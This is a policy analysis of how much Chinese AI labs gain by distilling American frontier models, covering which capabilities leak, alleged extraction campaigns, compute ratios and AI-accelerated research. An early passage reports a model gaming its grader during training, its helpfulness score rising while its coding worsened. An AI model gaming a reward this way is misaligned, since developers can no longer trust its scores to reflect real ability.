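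When a model grades a student model's answer, the grade can be much shorter than a worked solution and may help the student improve more. Gudibande and colleagues warn that the original model's ability roughly limits what an imitator can achieve. Training on grades may raise that limit, because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one.

A model can learn to exploit its grader. In one of DeepSeek's runs, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model's programming got worse. DeepSeek therefore used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of training. A rival gets useful judgements from an American model on difficult work with no clear right answer, but it still has to stop its own model from gaming them.

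### What outputs carry poorly or not at all

Pretraining gives a model its broad knowledge, and distillation passes on only a little of it. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 3,400 times as many as the 800,000 examples contain. Even the large campaigns against American companies collected far fewer tokens than that. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that three Chinese companies' exchanges with Claude totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, or 1% to 3% of V3's pretraining data.

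Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that OpenAI's "mini" models, which OpenAI distils from its larger ones, often do worse on recall-heavy tasks. In DeepSeek's tests, the gap between o1-mini and the full o1 was much larger on obscure facts, where they scored 7% and 47%, than on the AIME maths competition, where they scored 63.6% and 79.2%.

The student model's size also affects its performance. After training on the same examples from R1, Qwen models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 28.9%, 55.5%, 69.7% and 72.6% on AIME. A rival that wants to match a frontier model therefore needs its own large base model and the chips to train it.

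Some outputs get into pretraining data without anyone querying a model for that purpose. DeepSeek says that it didn't deliberately add synthetic data when it pretrained V3, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly.

Reinforcement learning also needs environments, which consist of tasks, the software in which a model attempts them, and a checker that determines whether it succeeded. A model's outputs don't include the environments its developer used, but a strong model can help a rival build new ones. DeepSeek, for example, needed tests for 7,655 competition programming problems. It had one of its older models write programs to generate the tests, used correct solutions to weed out invalid ones, and kept those that caught faulty solutions.

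Rivals can also buy environments, and ChinaTalk says these, like other training data, often get much cheaper within months. CNAS describes China's industry for environments and expert-written data as relatively underdeveloped, which would give Chinese developers another reason to distil.

A model's outputs reveal little about how it was trained, but they do show that some method works, which can help other laboratories decide where to put their effort. Epoch AI points out that several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, and that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could learn how to train a model from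 an American model's outputs.

Much of the remaining know-how moves with people, and the leading American laboratories can outbid Chinese ones for them. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Researchers and ideas move in both directions, so this leakage also helps the leader.

Chips don't leak through outputs either. A distiller uses American chips while its queries run, but it needs its own to train on the answers and to run the finished model for customers. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can bring a follower close to broad frontier capability with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

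The provider also keeps its revenue and customers, and a distiller with paid accounts adds to its sales. The provider loses money later if the student model becomes good enough to compete for the same customers.

### Does distillation provide more than a starting point?

All these experiments are consistent with a more modest view of distillation, in which it mainly gives a laboratory a good starting point for its own reinforcement learning. A developer uses another model's traces early in training. The large gains come later, when its model learns from its own attempts. Another model's traces are a poor fit at that stage because the developer's model wouldn't have produced them itself. The difficult work is building varied environments with checkers that the model can't fool, and a distiller still has to do it. Chinese laboratories distil because it is cheaper than paying experts to write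 out solutions. If American companies cut off access, Chinese laboratories could pay Chinese experts to do this, much as American laboratories pay experts now.

R1-Zero is the best evidence for this view. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's paper, reports that training with rewards and no worked examples raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. The paper concludes that a developer needs hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute. At the rental price DeepSeek assumes, training R1-Zero would have cost about $202,000, an amount any serious laboratory could afford.

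One could object that V3 had already picked up some reasoning from OpenAI's answers on the web. DeepSeek can partly answer this objection because it also ran reinforcement learning on a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. Alibaba's base model therefore couldn't have been trained on the OpenAI reasoning model's outputs. After DeepSeek's training, it scored 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for Alibaba's ordinary version.

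Agentic coding is a harder case for the modest view. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real faults in software, R1-Zero scored 43.2%, barely above the 42.0% of V3, which DeepSeek classes as a non-reasoning model. DeepSeek says it had done little reinforcement learning on software tasks because they take a long time to check. On Aider, another coding test, a later stage of R1's development raised the score from 25.6% to 44.8%. DeepSeek attributes the gain to supervised examples of software engineering and other general text, but part of it only recovered lost ability, since V3 had already scored 49.6%. DeepSeek expected to speed up the checking, so these results are better evidence about early 2025 than about today's labs.

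The starting point matters more when success is rare. If a model succeeds at a task 1% of the time, all 16 attempts in a group will fail 85% of the time. Every attempt then gets the same reward, so the model learns nothing about which approach is better. If imitation first raises its success rate to 20%, only 3% of groups fail completely. CNAS describes the same effect as a flywheel, in which a model that has learned from good examples can solve more practice problems and so learns from harder ones. On long coding tasks, where each attempt is slow and expensive, a good starting point could save a lab short of chips much of its training budget.

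Chinese companies seem to value coding trajectories. According to Anthropic figures reported by ChinaTalk, MiniMax's campaign focused on agentic coding and made up about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026. Alibaba's later campaign of 151 million exchanges targeted software engineering and other long tasks. CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market wouldn't make this effort unless it helped them. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that they depend on the data, because a cheap shortcut is worth taking even if they could manage without it.

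Test results don't settle whether trajectories leak well, either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in coding, as one would expect if they do, but CNAS concedes that the same pattern would appear if Chinese developers had prioritized commercially useful skills. On the long programming projects that Bloomberg Intelligence compared, GLM-5.2 scored half as high as Claude Opus 4.8, so whatever Chinese developers had copied by then had not closed the gap on that kind of work.

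The view that model outputs help followers only modestly is strongest for mathematics and contest programming, where a computer can check an answer almost instantly. In agentic coding, that view probably understates how much of a starting point the outputs provide. Even there, Epoch AI expects followers to need their own environments and large-scale reinforcement learning, so losing access to American models would make their progress slower and more expensive but would not end it.

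### What leaks and what stays

| Part of the lead | Does it leak through outputs? | How it leaks, or what the rival still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Style and format | Readily | Training on ordinary answers is enough |
| Answers in a narrow skill | Readily | Thousands of targeted examples can be enough, given a capable base model |
| Reasoning traces | Readily if visible, partly if hidden | The rival can copy visible traces and write substitutes for hidden ones |
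| Agentic trajectories | Readily | Actions stay visible, and the rival can test the results |
| A model's judgements | Partly | They can guide the rival's own training, but its model may learn to exploit the grader |
| Pretraining scale | Partly | Outputs carry some knowledge, but the rival needs its own large base model |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | Partly | A strong model can help write tasks and tests; the rival must build or buy the rest |
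| Training methods | Hardly at all | Outputs show that a method works; details travel through papers, staff and experiments |
| Chips | No | The rival must buy, rent, smuggle or make them |
| Revenue and customers | No | The rival must win them with a competing product |
| Staff and know-how | No | The rival must hire or train people |

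## How much of the lead distillation removes

To estimate how many months copying saves Chinese developers, you need to know how far behind their models would be if they had never trained on American outputs. ChinaTalk writes that distance as today's gap plus X, where X is whatever China gains from American advances. Nobody can observe X directly, so people infer it from the amount of data Chinese companies have collected, or from how much better Chinese models are than one would expect from their developers' chips.

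### What Anthropic says Chinese companies collected

Most of the public numbers come from Anthropic. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). An exchange is roughly one request to Claude and its response. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

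In June Anthropic accused Alibaba, in a letter that Reuters saw. It counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, through almost 25,000 accounts, as Freifeld reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). New counts for five companies followed in September, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026):

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
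|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu AI | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The daily averages assume that Alibaba and Moonshot were active for the full three months. Alibaba's total is twelve times DeepSeek's, but its daily rate is only about twice as high, so comparing totals can be misleading.

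The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so you can't add them together. If Alibaba collected the 28.8 million exchanges at an even rate, about 23 million of them date from May and early June and are probably part of the 151 million. The other 6 million or so, from late April, would bring the total to about 157 million. Alibaba would then have collected the other 128 million of the 151 million in the eight weeks after 5 June, at 2.3 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate. That is plausible, because Anthropic says the campaign peaked at nearly 3 million a day. But Anthropic may have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after writing the letter, in which case the daily rate rose by less.

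The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges. Including the 16 million from February, Anthropic has alleged over 200 million. If the later exchanges were as long as Nathan Lambert's estimate for the February ones, they would contain 1.7 to 4.6 trillion tokens, equal to 12% to 31% of the data DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Many of these tokens may be repeats, since a coding agent usually resends the earlier conversation with each new request.

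Not every exchange became a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off Claude's answers as their own models', and Anthropic knows only that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges. But the counts leave out any campaign that Anthropic missed, the transcripts that SenseTime bought from resellers, and everything that Chinese companies collected from other American providers.

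### How far to trust the allegations

Anthropic attributes the campaigns using account data, internet addresses and tips from partner companies, most of which outsiders can't check. It also has a stake in the matter because it advocates tighter export controls. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) connects the June accusation to the company's stock-market listing, because investors want to know how well Anthropic can protect its models from Chinese rivals. A company in that position would benefit from government protection, but it has little reason to exaggerate how easily others can copy its product.

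Other accusers support parts of this account. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest outputs. The White House says Moonshot used illicitly obtained American data to train Kimi K3.

Chinese officials have mostly defended distillation. When American officials complained about it at meetings in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts called it a standard technique, The Straits Times reports. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no specific commitments. Fudan University (2026) published a commentary arguing that a White House memo on distillation is meant to keep the competitive order in line with American interests. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories reject the claim that distillation explains their major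 advances. A laboratory could say this without contradiction even if it had collected data for distillation, as long as it thinks the data made little difference.

In Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, a blogger who had recently visited most of the leading Chinese labs objects that people in Washington talk as if all of China distils, when Anthropic had accused only three companies. The objection is somewhat weaker now that Anthropic accuses seven, including Alibaba but not ByteDance.

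Even if every count is right, the counts measure the effort put into distillation and not how much it helped. Anthropic said in February that recent Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models. In September it said its own experiments had produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected, but it didn't estimate how many months of the American lead those gains would remove. Some distillation in China isn't aimed at the frontier. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in The Straits Times, found Beijing encouraging the practice to get small, cheap models into factories. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict AI models because of it.

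### The Institute for Progress estimate

The Institute for Progress (IFP) has made the most explicit attempt to answer that question. ChinaTalk describes its reasoning roughly as follows:

1. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones.
2. In the past, an advantage of that size has been worth about 13 months.
3. Judging by evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1, distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months.

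That leaves a gap of 6.5 months, which is close to the gap people measure.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in doublings, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the previous amount of compute:

- lead from compute = months per doubling × number of doublings

Sixteen times as much compute is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. The 6.5 months that distillation recovers equal two doublings, or four times as much compute. 80,000 Hours likewise says that distillation is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

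Changing any of the three inputs changes the result considerably:

| Compute advantage | Months per doubling | Distillation equals this much extra compute | Lead from compute alone | Months recovered | Lead that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times (IFP) | 3.25 | 4 times | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 8 times | 3.25 | 4 times | 9.8 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| 32 times | 3.25 | 4 times | 16.3 | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| 16 times | 3.25 | 2 times | 13 | 3.3 | 9.8 |
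| 16 times | 2 | 4 times | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 16 times | 4.5 | 4 times | 18 | 9 | 9 |

The compute advantage depends on which laboratories are compared and how much of their compute goes into new models instead of serving customers. An older AI Futures Project article put Google at about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI at 5–10% and DeepSeek at barely 1%. By those estimates, OpenAI has at least five times as much compute as DeepSeek, and Google has about 15 times as much. If each doubling of compute adds 3.25 months, the expected lead would be 7.5 to 12.7 months. Since the measured gap is about 6.5 months, distillation and every other source of catching up would together remove roughly one to six months of the lead.

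This ratio can also change quickly. New U.S. limits on renting chips abroad should raise it. More money for Chinese companies could lower it. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that Chinese laboratories are short of compute because of limited capital as well as export controls.

How many months of lead each doubling of compute provides is just as uncertain. If a doubling adds a fixed number of points to a model's score, it is worth fewer months when the frontier is moving faster. American models now gain points more than twice as fast as they did before reasoning models arrived, so an estimate based on the slower period would overstate how many months today's compute advantage is worth.

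The figure for distillation has the least evidence. In the R1 experiments, DeepSeek owned the teacher, so it had the full reasoning traces, and the students were small models, which gain most from a teacher. A company distilling Claude into a frontier-sized model has neither advantage, but it has far more data and can use Claude as a grader as well as a teacher. We therefore can't tell from the R1 results whether distillation would work better or worse for that company than it did for DeepSeek.

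The measured gap is only a partial check on estimates of the gain from distillation. If distillation were equivalent to having ten times as much compute, a 16-fold American compute advantage would leave a lead of only about two months, and hardly anyone thinks the lead is that small. However, an eightfold compute advantage and a twofold gain from distillation would also leave a lead of 6.5 months, and that gain is half of what IFP estimates.

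ChinaTalk's own adjustments show how sensitive the calculation is. It thinks the true lead is about two months longer than release dates suggest, because American companies hold their best models back. That raises the measured gap from seven months to nine. If compute alone should produce a 13-month lead, as IFP estimates, only four months are left to attribute to distillation. But ChinaTalk also suspects that China gains more than 6.5 months from America, which would put an unaided China more than 15.5 months behind. ChinaTalk's two estimates can both be right only if America's advantages are worth more than 13 months.

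It also isn't clear whether distillation recovers half of any lead or multiplies a follower's compute by four. At a 16-fold compute advantage, the two have the same effect. If export controls raised the advantage to 32-fold, America would remain 9.8 months ahead if distillation quadrupled the follower's compute, but only 8.1 months ahead if it recovered half the lead. Tighter chip controls would lengthen the lead in both cases, but by twice as much if distillation multiplies compute by a fixed amount.

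### Other estimates

Saif Khan estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, which is a similar proportion to IFP's estimate but fewer months. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* starts from a gap of three to six months, so almost doubling it would add somewhat less than three to six months. IFP starts from a longer gap, and doubling it adds 6.5 months. At the low end of Khan's range, distillation might be worth less than half as many months as IFP estimates.

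According to ChinaTalk, most other estimates are in a similar range, though they vary a good deal. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation might cut the compute a follower needs severalfold but probably not tenfold, which is compatible with IFP's factor of four. Tom's Hardware reports a possible gap of nine months, and Anthropic hopes for 12 to 24 months. Both figures depend on tighter chip rules as well as less distillation, so neither measures the effect of stopping distillation alone.

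These estimates make three to six and a half months a reasonable range for how much distillation shortens China's lag. The upper end comes from IFP's method, and the lower end from applying Khan's proportion to the smallest gap that researchers quote. If China is now six or seven months behind, it would be roughly 9 to 13 months behind without distillation. The range is based more on judgement than measurement, and a true value outside it wouldn't be surprising.

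### Homegrown talent and other kinds of fast-following

Many people credit Chinese engineers with the progress that Anthropic attributes to distilling Claude. By the Hindustan Times' count of papers at NeurIPS, the main international AI conference, more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, though many of them work in America. AI Under Heaven says Chinese laboratories lead the world in research on making models efficient, and cites DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to run.

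If that is the explanation, IFP has counted some Chinese ingenuity as copying. ChinaTalk doubts it because laboratories with more compute can run more experiments and should therefore find more improvements, and because Chinese discoveries also spread to American laboratories. The second reason seems to me stronger in principle than any count of inventions, since an improvement that both sides adopt makes both more efficient and leaves the gap about where it was. Only improvements that Chinese companies keep to themselves, or that help most when chips are scarce, can explain why those companies are closer than their compute would suggest.

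Fast-following that doesn't rely on model outputs is harder to separate from distillation. A follower can wait for datasets and practice environments to get cheaper and spend the savings elsewhere, and it can avoid paying for research that the leader has shown to be a dead end. It would keep both benefits if it lost access to American models' outputs, so an estimate for all fast-following should be higher than an estimate for distillation alone.

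Epoch AI doubts that such spillovers could make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even if a follower knew exactly how to reproduce a new model on the day of its release, it would still have to train its own. If that took three months, the leader would have made three more months of progress by then. In practice, the follower also has to find out which methods work, so it falls further behind.

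### Why a steady lag doesn't prove copying

Chinese equivalents of American models appear some four to six months after the originals, a pattern that AI Under Heaven says anyone following Chinese releases will notice. This steady lag is consistent with copying but doesn't prove it. If a company took a month to collect outputs from each new American model, three months to train on them and two months to prepare a release, it would always be six months behind.

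But a company that copied nothing could show the same lag. Suppose Chinese laboratories have one-sixteenth of the compute that American ones have, and both amounts grow at the same steady rate. The Chinese laboratories then reach each level of compute a fixed time after the American ones do. If compute drives capability, their models trail by a constant number of months, even without distillation. Published research and shared suppliers of training data can also keep both groups advancing at a similar pace.

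A change in the pace of American progress would help distinguish copying from independent development. If American companies stopped releasing better models, a pure copier would run out of new material within months, while an independent developer would keep improving. The closest past example is from late 2024, when reasoning models arrived and American progress sped up. Chinese progress must have sped up too, or the gap would have grown much wider than the seven-month average that Epoch AI reports. This suggests that Chinese developers learned something from America, though not necessarily by distillation. DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero that once a laboratory knew the approach was promising, it could teach a model to reason without a teacher's worked solutions.

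Direct signs of copying are also limited evidence. The Hindustan Times reports that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones, and that some occasionally identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. Their training data clearly included American models' outputs, but a model can pick up these traits from ordinary web pages, and the traits don't show how much its abilities improved. According to CFR, the White House attributed Kimi K3 to banned American chips in Thailand as well as distillation, so even the White House doesn't credit copying with the whole result.

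### How fast the gap would grow without American outputs

A China that had never distilled American models is different from a China that loses access to them now. Chinese companies would keep the models they have already trained and the exchanges they have already saved, so an extra six months wouldn't appear overnight. The backward-looking gap grows according to how much slower the follower becomes:

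- months added to the gap per month = 1 − (follower's speed ÷ leader's speed)

If Chinese progress fell to half the American rate, the gap would grow by half a month every month, so it would take 13 months to add the 6.5 months that IFP attributes to distillation. At three-quarters of the American rate, it would take 26 months. If Chinese companies replaced the lost data in the meantime, by paying experts or distilling American open-weight models, the gap might never grow that much.

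ByteDance may offer a test, since its founder has barred its AI division from distilling other companies' models. If its models kept pace with those of its Chinese rivals, that would be evidence that distillation helps less than IFP thinks. The evidence would be imperfect, because ByteDance is richer than most of those rivals and can still benefit from everything else that American companies do first. Anthropic claims that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, which would allow a broader test, but any effect may take months to appear because Chinese developers may still be training on data they collected earlier.

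## Inference compute and deployment scale

Even if distillation closed the whole capability gap, American companies would still have many more chips to run their models on, as Lennart Heim argued in his 2025 commentary for RAND. He expected Chinese models to match American ones by the end of that year and thought Washington would overreact, even though matching a model is much easier than matching the industry around it.

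Heim compares chips to factory equipment. A manufacturer with one production line can still build a flagship product, and a country short of chips can still train an excellent model, because even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. But a manufacturer with ten factories can spread its fixed costs over more units, try out more products and reinvest what it saves. Heim also compares AI systems to remote colleagues. A country with ten times as much compute can put about ten times as many of them to work on drug discovery, logistics or AI research.

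Chinese models still trail by six or seven months, so Heim's forecast overestimated China's progress. This doesn't weaken his argument, which is about what the United States would keep if the models were equal. His "10 times" figure is less well supported, because his own chart shows the United States with 77% of compute and China with 12%, a ratio of about 6.4.

### How much compute each side has

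Researchers usually count compute in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the rated processing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. The ratio is about seven to one and seems to be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter, cites yearly figures from Epoch that put the American share of new compute at 60–63% from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

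Estimates of China's total compute vary more. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrives at 2.8 million in two ways. One analyst added up the chips China could have bought, smuggled, made or rented, and another worked out how many China would need to train and run its models. The agreement lends the figure some support, but ChinaTalk claims it is accurate only to within an order of magnitude. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports higher estimates from IFP of 4.6 million in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027. Part of the spread probably comes from growth over time, and part comes from guesses about smuggled and rented chips.

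China makes few of these chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Each Huawei chip has roughly a seventh of the processing power of an Nvidia chip, so Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4%. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor. Huawei relies on stockpiled and smuggled memory and on a slower substitute. If it used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even though it assumes Huawei makes more chips than Epoch expects.

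Nvidia isn't America's only supplier. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's own chips in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Huawei will make all year. Counting all American production therefore gives a higher ratio. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an IFP estimate of 6.89 million B300-equivalents for the United States in 2026 and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei. (The B300 is a recent Nvidia chip.)

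Production ratios overstate the gap in the chips each side can use, because China also buys, smuggles and rents foreign chips. IFP estimates that Chinese companies rent 1 million H100-equivalents abroad and will rent 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Tencent rents from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia chips in Norway, but 80,000 Hours places most of the rented capacity in Malaysia and Singapore. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates a total between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, with the low end more likely. New American limits on renting, which took effect in November, may keep the total below IFP's forecast.

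| What is compared | American advantage | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Compute supplied to each country since 2022 | About 7 times | Epoch AI |
| Compute of the leading laboratories | 16 times | IFP |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | About 25 times | Epoch AI |
| All American output and Huawei's in 2026 | 43 to 111 times | IFP, cited by Feith |

The most quoted figure, 16, is a ratio of training compute, according to ServerNews, though people often treat it as a comparison of the two countries overall. Seven is the better starting point for estimating the number of AI workers across a whole economy.

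China's compute is growing, but probably not fast enough to maintain its share of the world's AI compute. IFP forecasts that China's compute will grow by a factor of 1.9 between 2026 and 2027, while Epoch finds that the world's AI compute grew by a factor of 2.6 in the past year. If both rates held for a year, China's share would fall by about a quarter.

China could offset some of this disadvantage by pooling its compute. The AI Futures Project imagined a scenario in which China puts two-thirds of its compute into a single national project while American compute stays split among rival companies. The Chinese project then has 10% of the world's compute, and the leading American one has 15–20%. With Epoch's lower estimate of China's share, the same degree of pooling would give the Chinese project about 7%, so the American leader would have two to three times as much. But the pooled chips couldn't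 also serve Chinese businesses, so pooling would increase America's advantage in deployment.

### More copies at work

Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow:

- number of copies = compute available for inference ÷ compute each copy uses

If a follower can run 10,000 copies of its model, a leader with 16 times as much compute can run 160,000 copies of an equally good model that needs the same compute per copy. If the follower distils its model into one that needs a quarter as much compute, it can run 40,000 copies, and the leader's advantage falls from 16 times as many copies to four times as many.

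This assumes that the cheap model does the work equally well, that the leader keeps using its expensive one, and that both sides devote the same share of their compute to inference. Changing the assumptions changes the ratio a good deal:

| Situation | Leader's advantage in copies |
|---|---|
| 16 times the compute, equally expensive models | 16 |
| The follower's model costs a quarter as much to run | 4 |
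| The leader also switches to a model that costs a quarter as much | 16 |
| 16 times the compute, but the follower uses half of its own for inference and the leader a quarter | 8 |
| 7 times the compute, and the follower's model costs a quarter as much | 1.75 |

The last row challenges Heim's argument the most. With the national ratio and a Chinese model that is cheap to run, an advantage of "10 times more AI workers" shrinks to less than twice as many. Chinese laboratories have worked hard to reduce running costs. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) describes models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, and others that save memory by storing their parameters in less precise numbers. However, the Chinese laboratories publish many of these methods, and American companies distil small models of their own, so the Chinese cost advantage may not last.

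Copies also differ in how much they get done. If the leader runs four times as many copies as the follower, and its model completes 60% of its tasks while the follower's completes 30%, the leader completes eight times as much work. Checking and repairing the failures would widen the gap.

Comparing chips by processing power may overstate the American advantage in inference. To produce each new token, a chip has to read the model's parameters and a stored record of the preceding text from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Somala points out in *Ban the H20* that Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with American export rules, generated up to 20% more tokens per second than the H100 on some work. Epoch's figures for 2026 suggest that Huawei's chips will have a twenty-fifth of the total processing power of Nvidia's, but about a twelfth of the total memory bandwidth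 if all of Nvidia's chips are B300s. Nvidia's better software would restore some of its advantage.

Inference also suits China's fragmented compute. Training a frontier model takes a large cluster of closely connected chips, but copies of a trained model can run in separate data centres. Somala therefore expects China's compute to become more useful as AI development depends more on inference.

### More thinking for each task

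A company can also give each copy more compute, so that it reasons for longer or tries a problem several times. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 5% of attempts. With independent attempts and a reliable checker:

- chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − chance per attempt)^(number of attempts)

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task in one attempt, it has a 19% chance of solving it at least once in four independent attempts and a 56% chance in 16. A leader with 16 times a follower's compute can thus get noticeably better results from the same model, although each extra attempt helps less than the one before. But if the leader uses 16 times as much compute on each task, it can run no more copies of the model than the follower.

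Extra attempts help little if nobody can recognise the right answer, and not at all if the model never finds it. Kimi K3 never took full control of the Chrome browser in the British and American tests, so a follower with many more chips might still have failed. When a model is close to succeeding, more compute can help it succeed, so a compute gap makes a capability gap wider in practice than standard tests suggest.

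Longer reasoning also produces training data. In Somala's account, developers use good solutions written by reasoning models to train a better base model, which then becomes a better reasoning model. A laboratory with more inference compute can use more problems in each round of this process.

### When AI does AI research

The most ambitious claim about compute is that it will turn a steady lead into a growing one. Anthropic, which favours tighter chip controls, argues that more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and that models will increasingly do this research themselves. Somala thinks even a small early advantage in inference could grow into a decisive one.

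The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the report at length. METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about 2 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

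METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI, but calls that number very uncertain. Anthropic's researchers mostly use their models as assistants, and METR saw only some signs that fully autonomous research would soon matter more.

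Staff gave much higher estimates in informal polls, saying the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company equally. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa infers from this that individual researchers became more than twice as productive, not eight times.

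The doubling is also uncertain, because Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real progress, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends this by saying that the details could give others a roadmap for going faster. That is a sensible precaution, but outsiders have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

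If Anthropic kept up its doubled speed while Chinese laboratories stayed at the old one, the American lead would grow by half a month every month, or six months a year. No such growth had appeared by the summer of 2026, when Chinese developers were taking five to eight months to beat the American records of the previous year, with no upward trend. They may have sped up too, or the acceleration may show mostly in models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic trained three unreleased models between July and October. Adding such models to the record raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 times, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

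It is also unclear how much of this acceleration depends on owning more chips. Giving every researcher an assistant doesn't take much compute if there are few researchers, and Qian notes that DeepSeek had only a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. A Chinese laboratory would probably have enough compute for the kind of help that METR describes, provided its model was good enough. It could even use an American model, since Anthropic says Chinese laboratories already use these as research tools. The leader's chips would matter much more once thousands of agents could do useful research without supervision.

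Even then, experiments would limit the pace, because someone has to test the agents' ideas on chips. The AI Futures Project modelled a laboratory whose research staff grew a thousandfold, every one of them as productive as the best human researchers, while its compute stayed the same. Research sped up only 25 times. If a smooth curve connects these figures:

- speed-up in research = (increase in researchers)^0.466

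By this formula, 16 times as many AI researchers would together work 3.6 times as fast, and four times as many would work 1.9 times as fast. A leader with 16 times as much compute can also run more experiments, so its speed advantage should be larger than 3.6 times. A shortage of compute makes extra researchers less useful, and the follower's shortage is worse.

For the lead to compound, each new model must speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the investigation and has little confidence in that finding. The leader must also keep its discoveries to itself long enough to benefit, and the AI Futures Project thinks leaks between companies have kept the top companies in both countries within about a year of each other. A compounding lead is plausible,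 and METR's findings make it more plausible than it was a year ago. But so far they show one company speeding up, and the gap between the countries hasn't clearly grown.

### Harm that needs only a few copies

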